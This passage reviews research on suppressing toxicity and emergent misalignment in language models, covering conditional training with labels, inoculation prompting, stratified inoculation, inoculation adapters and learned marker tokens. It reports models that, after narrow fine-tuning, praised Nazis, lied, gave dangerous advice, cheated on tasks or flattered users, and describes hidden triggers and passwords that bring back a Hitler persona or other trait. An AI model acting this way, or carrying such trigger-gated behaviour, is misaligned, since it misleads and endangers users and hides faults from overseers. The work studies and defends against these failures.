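Gehman and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 with labels on a random sample of documents, and the labels helped only modestly. Without a prompt, about 1.2% of its continuations were toxic, compared with 1.6% for the original model and 0.4% after training on clean text. A label on a whole document is a weak signal, since most sentences in a toxic document are harmless. Toxic documents are also rare in a random sample, so text with the harmless label differs little from web text in general.

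Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, found that labels worked substantially better on individual sentences. They trained models with the smallest GPT-2 design (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. They scored every sentence with the classifier Detoxify and put one of two special tokens in front of it, depending on whether the score was above or below a threshold. They compared this method, which they call conditional training, with the ordinary loss and several alternatives.

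The table shows each method applied to the football prompt, assuming a perfect classifier and treating each reply as one document. The last column gives the experiment's main toxicity result.

| Method | Treatment of toxic text | Share of insults at the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | Same as other text | 70% | Average toxicity score of 0.0141 |
| Filtering | Drop documents with a high average score | 0% | Second-lowest toxicity |
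| Labels | Put the "bad" marker before each toxic sentence | 0% after "good" | Average toxicity score of 0.0011 |
| Unlikelihood loss | Penalise each token of a toxic sentence | 0% | Much lower toxicity, but very low accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage |
| Reward weighting | Multiply the loss on each sentence by exp(R/β) | 24% with β = 0.5 | Slightly lower toxicity, with a marked loss of general ability |

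In reward weighting, R is minus the toxicity score, so an insult with R = −1 gets e^(−2), or 14%, of the weight of a harmless reply. The optimum of reward weighting is the data distribution reweighted by the reward. Attribute-driven training with the same β reaches 1.5% because it reweights the original model instead. Korbak and colleagues also tried a version of reward weighting that subtracts a predicted reward from the actual one, and it did about as poorly.

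The scores come from 4,096 samples that each model generated without a prompt. Labels cut the average score by a factor of 13. Among the models trained with alternatives to the ordinary loss, the model with labels had the output distribution closest to GPT-3's. It also predicted last words slightly better than the model trained with the ordinary loss, but its samples were somewhat less diverse. The same classifier, Detoxify, assigned the labels and scored the samples, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier.

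Korbak and colleagues tested the models by having InstructGPT write prompts likely to draw an offensive reply, then using the most successful prompts as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, the model trained with labels still scored up to ten times lower for offensiveness than the model trained with the ordinary loss. The unlikelihood model was the most resistant to these prompts, though it was poor at predicting text. Every model's score kept rising from round to round without levelling off.

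Labels worked best when used from the start of training. When Korbak and colleagues used the ordinary loss for the first half or the first 90% of the tokens and labels only for the rest, the models were more toxic than those trained with labels throughout. Leaks of personal data also increased, from a score of 0.0013 with labels throughout to 0.0018 with labels in the second half only. A developer who fine-tunes a finished model should therefore expect a smaller reduction than the factor of 13.

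### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, a team led by Jan Betley discovered emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behavior from narrow training data to unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests that the assistant answered with insecure code and no warning. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. In the usual test, the model answers eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, about 100 times each, and another model judges the answers.

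Next-token training on insecure code rewards a model only for writing such code after coding requests. The model can lower its loss by learning that one habit or by becoming more malicious in general, since a malicious assistant would also write insecure code. The training loss doesn't distinguish between the two. But the prompt's description of the code does affect the result. Betley's team trained other models on the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Those models showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions.

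### Requesting the unwanted trait during training

Two teams turned this observation into a general method and published it in the same month, October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, use the same procedure:

1. Write an instruction that requests the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
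2. Add it to the prompt of every training example that may show the trait, and leave the answers alone.
3. Fine-tune with the ordinary next-token loss on the answers.
4. Leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

Inoculation requires only a description of the trait, whereas labels require a classifier. Labelled training data commonly includes the context that users will meet, the "good" label. But when every example carries the inoculation instruction, prompts without it never occur in training, so they have zero weight in the loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine how the model responds to those prompts, and any benefit depends on how the training generalises.

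Tan and colleagues show the effect in a simple case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and then gave it general prompts. It answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model reliably answered in French. In the reverse experiment, it reliably answered in Spanish.

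They then applied the "malicious, evil" instruction to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: the insecure code, answers that cheat on their tasks, and odd but harmless preferences, such as a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment on all three. Even without the instruction, the models still showed the narrow habit that the data taught, such as writing insecure code. Removing that habit as well would require an instruction that describes it.

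In a test on toxic text, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a 2024 Alibaba model without instruction training, on 24,000 replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's opinions. They chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic, averaging 5.8 out of 10 for persuasiveness and 0.36 out of 1 on OpenAI's harassment classifier. They wanted the model to learn to persuade without harassing. Four of the five inoculating instructions led to less harassment than training normally and adding a request for politeness when the model is used. Persuasiveness rose slightly, perhaps because the judge, a Claude model, rates polite replies as more persuasive.

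How well the instruction worked depended on its wording. Asking for "a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than asking for a harassing one, and asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation service did not work. In another test, on flattery in mathematics problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

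According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported in 2025 that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning for production models.

### Why an expected trait spreads less

Both teams attribute the effect to the training answers being less surprising when the instruction already makes the model likely to show the trait. Training then pushes the model less to change in general. In the football example, the slope of the loss at the first training step is the model's share of insults minus the data's. Without an instruction, the slope is 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6, a strong push towards insults. If an instruction raises the model's share to 60% before training, the slope is only 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1.

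Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula for the end of training. Let T be the level of the trait in the data, e the untrained model's level with the instruction and n its level without it. If training brings the model to T with the instruction present, then its level without the instruction becomes

n + k(T − e)

where k measures how well the change carries over from one context to the other. The table uses k = 1, the football data's 70% and the model's original 10%.

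| Instruction during training | Insults with it, before training | Initial slope | Predicted insults without it, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | −0.6 | 70% |
| Weak | 20% | −0.5 | 60% |
| Strong | 60% | −0.1 | 20% |
| As strong as the data | 70% | 0 | 10% |
| Stronger than the data | 80% | +0.1 | 0% |

The formula lets a developer compare instructions before training by measuring how strongly each one draws out the trait. In four tests, this measure correlated with the instruction's later success at between 0.57 and 0.90, with 0.69 for the toxic Reddit replies. In a separate experiment on GPT-4.1 mini with eight traits, k was consistently close to 1. But the formula is approximate. One of the best inoculations against cheating on code was a worked example of cheating, which hadn't led the model to cheat at all before training.

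A different explanation is that the model ties everything it learns to the unusual prompt. Some of Tan and colleagues' results count against this. An irrelevant string of characters did not inoculate against emergent misalignment, and neither did a sentence that mentioned writing code but not the errors. They also taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction. The same method worked less well with Alice, who writes in capitals. The prompt's meaning clearly matters, but these tests don't rule out that the model also ties some of what it learns to the unusual prompt.

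### Harmless data and KL penalties in the same tests

Dubiński and colleagues compared inoculation with mixing in harmless data, using the insecure code for both. They mixed the code with ordinary helpful answers in various proportions. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They repeated the questions with a system prompt that asked for the answer in a Python template. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

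The theory of labels accounts for this. Coding requests look different from ordinary conversation, so the model that best fits the mixture behaves badly only after coding requests. Adding harmless data therefore turns the format of a coding request into a label. In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a set of recipes in which the 20% that were for fish contained poison and the rest were safe. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

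Training on harmless data afterwards removed more of the misalignment. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and with the Python template 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues measured their 94% reduction from mixing in selected instruction data on questions unrelated to the training subject, so they might have found more harm if they had included cues from the training data.

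Riché and colleagues compared inoculation prompting with a KL penalty in nine set-ups. Each dataset combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French answers that recommend dangerous sports. The penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour on neutral text. It gave the worst overall balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, even though the researchers chose the best of three penalty strengths for each set-up. Inoculation prompting was among the best of the existing methods.

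This result differs from the earlier experiments, in which a KL penalty removed more than 90% of the harm on unrelated questions, because success meant something different there. A KL penalty resists every change outside the training task. That works well when the developer wants nothing to spread, but here the developer wanted the French to spread without the bad advice. The result also fits Kaczér and colleagues' finding that the penalty kept a model from learning algebra with swapped symbols.

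### When the trait returns

The most serious objection to inoculation is that it may hide the trait behind a trigger. The clearest numbers come from a dataset that combines 3,000 harmless examples with 90 answers that match Hitler's biography without naming him, for example by giving Wagner as a favourite composer. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the dataset's unusual answer format. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and trained ten models. Seven of them gave that name in at most 1% of answers without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% with it, far above the rate without inoculation.

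A developer can avoid using the exact instruction, but similar ones also brought the persona back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the persona in some cases. The pattern was weaker for broader misalignment, which appeared in 11% of answers without inoculation, 6% after it and 13% with the instruction restored. A differently worded instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

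The original experiment on code for teaching had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing a class, but almost never on the standard questions. For models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction, even harmless prompts, such as a request to be direct and honest, were enough to trigger misaligned answers.

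These results are expected given the weights in the loss. If every harmful example begins with the same instruction and no example begins with a similar but harmless instruction, the training data don't show the model where the trait should stop.

Inoculation doesn't always make a model more likely to show the unwanted trait on request. In tests by Wichers and colleagues, it did so for two of six models. When they asked their Reddit model for a mean reply, the inoculated version was less abusive than the one with ordinary training.

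One proposed remedy is to train a model on answers it wrote itself under the instruction, as happens in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong trivia answers. GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under similar or opposite instructions. About 12% of its answers were misaligned under the exact training instruction, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. The approach also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

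### Losing wanted traits

Inoculation can also suppress what the developer wants to teach. In Tan and colleagues' tests, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it learn less of the capital letters that came with the Spanish, though a Qwen model did not have this problem. Wichers and colleagues tried to teach empathy from answers that were both empathetic and playful, while inoculating against playfulness, and the model learned neither. Their formula explains this result. Playful answers tend to be warm, so the instruction also raised empathy before training and left little of it to learn. The method worked well when the wanted trait was playfulness and the unwanted one was brevity.

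When training text is both persuasive and abusive, inoculation could reduce how much a model learns about arguing. This would happen if a request for a mean reply also makes the model argue more forcefully. The Reddit test showed no such loss, but its judge seemed to prefer politeness, which could have hidden one.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the lost traits and the triggers with a method called stratified inoculation. It needs a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, which was 5% of the data in the paper's experiments. Training repeats these examples until they make up 25% of the training mix, and pairs them with varied prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated remarks and direct negations of the inoculating instruction. The other 75% are the mixed examples, all with the instruction.

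This makes the loss cover contexts for which ordinary inoculation has no training examples, including prompts that resemble the instruction but don't ask for the trait. The method is then similar to Korbak and colleagues' use of labels, except that the developer has to identify only a few clean examples with confidence.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six pairs of traits, none of which involved toxic language. In every set-up, stratified inoculation reduced the unwanted trait more than ordinary inoculation did, averaged over prompts that didn't request that trait. It also kept more of the wanted trait on average, and led to less emergent misalignment in all three set-ups with harmful advice. Repeating the clean examples with the instruction still attached helped less, so changing the prompt accounts for part of the benefit. Training on only the clean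 5% of examples taught less of the wanted trait, and repeating them for as long as the full training often lowered the quality of the answers.

Harmful answers mistakenly included among the clean examples brought back much of the unwanted trait, while clean answers among the inoculated ones did little damage. This suggests using a strict threshold for toxicity, so that only text with very low scores counts as clean.

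The trait still appears when someone asks for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this effect by replacing some of the harmful answers under the instruction with clean ones. As they replaced up to half, the trait's level under the instruction fell roughly in proportion to the share of harmful answers left, as expected from a loss that rewards matching the data's frequencies. They also trained models to show the trait only when the instruction came with a particular password. Even the most effective wrong password produced much less of the trait than the correct one. A company could then delete the password from any request before the model receives it.

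### Traits that a prompt can't elicit

An instruction can inoculate only if the model follows it. This is a particular difficulty for toxicity, since models with safety training usually refuse to write hate speech. Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an inoculation adapter, a small set of added parameters of the kind used in low-rank adaptation:

1. Train an adapter on separate examples that show only the unwanted trait.
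2. Attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data.
3. Discard the first adapter and use only the second.

While the first adapter is attached, the model already shows the trait, so the loss pushes the second adapter less toward it. This works even if the model doesn't show the trait on request, as long as training can teach it the trait.

In one set-up, the data combined hate speech with writing in capitals, and the developer wanted the model to learn only the capitals. The safety-trained model refused the inoculating instruction, and prompting didn't stop it from learning hate speech, but the adapter did. The adapter also worked with a model that had no instruction training, and with a cipher that the model couldn't write beforehand. In the cipher test, the model saw only encoded French, yet it learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning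 the cipher.

Across all nine set-ups, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits and created fewer and weaker triggers than prompting, but it kept less of the wanted traits. Versions with trainable gates, which adjust the adapter's strength from token to token, kept more, though the version that kept the most also created more triggers. The averages have wide margins of error, so the adapter's overall lead over prompting is uncertain. The stronger reason to use the adapter for toxic text is its success on traits that the model refuses to show.

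### A marker with a learned meaning

Ordinary words such as "roleplaying" can appear in a user's prompt by accident, so O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried a new token that no user would type. A new token means nothing to the model at first, and irrelevant strings don't inoculate. They therefore gave the token a meaning in mid-training, an extra round of next-token training between pre-training and fine-tuning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia on about 300 million tokens of invented documents. In these documents, the token marks a quarantine mode, and AI systems behave harmfully in that mode and normally outside it.

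After general instruction training, they fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations containing risky medical, financial or sports advice, with the token in the system prompt, and then tested it without the token. The table gives the share of misaligned responses, averaged over five versions of the data in different writing styles.

| Model and test prompt | Requests for advice | Other tests |
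|---|---|---|
| No mid-training, ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Mid-training, ordinary prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Mid-training, "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Mid-training, "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Mid-training more than halved misalignment, and the writing styles still carried over to ordinary prompts. Adding the same characters to the prompt without the mid-training didn't help, so the benefit depended partly on the meaning the model had learned. But the last two rows show that the new token didn't prevent accidental triggers. The ordinary English word "quarantine" alone undid the benefit, although the training documents used it only in the token's name. Before the model trained on risky advice, the same prompts produced almost no misalignment.

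Inoculation prompting, which requires no mid-training, did better on requests for advice and about as well on the other tests. Using more documents did not reliably help. In a separate series of runs, misalignment on requests for advice was 0.26 with 300 million tokens of documents and 0.38 with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with so many examples of harmful behaviour, the model may learn the behaviour better than the condition attached to it. The settings that worked for a model with 120 billion parameters were ineffective at 30 billion and only partly effective at 550 billion.

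One choice did make a clear difference. O'Brien and colleagues masked the loss on the marker itself, so the model saw the token as context but never learned to predict it. An otherwise identical model without the mask was markedly more misaligned on ordinary prompts. They don't know why, but the arithmetic of labels suggests a reason. A model's behaviour without a marker is an average over the markers it might expect:

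q(y | x) = Σ q(c | x) · q(y | x, c)

A model that learns to predict the quarantine token assigns a higher probability q(c | x) to the harmful context, and may treat an ordinary prompt as partly belonging to that context. If the loss on the token is masked, the model learns what follows the token without learning to predict the token itself.
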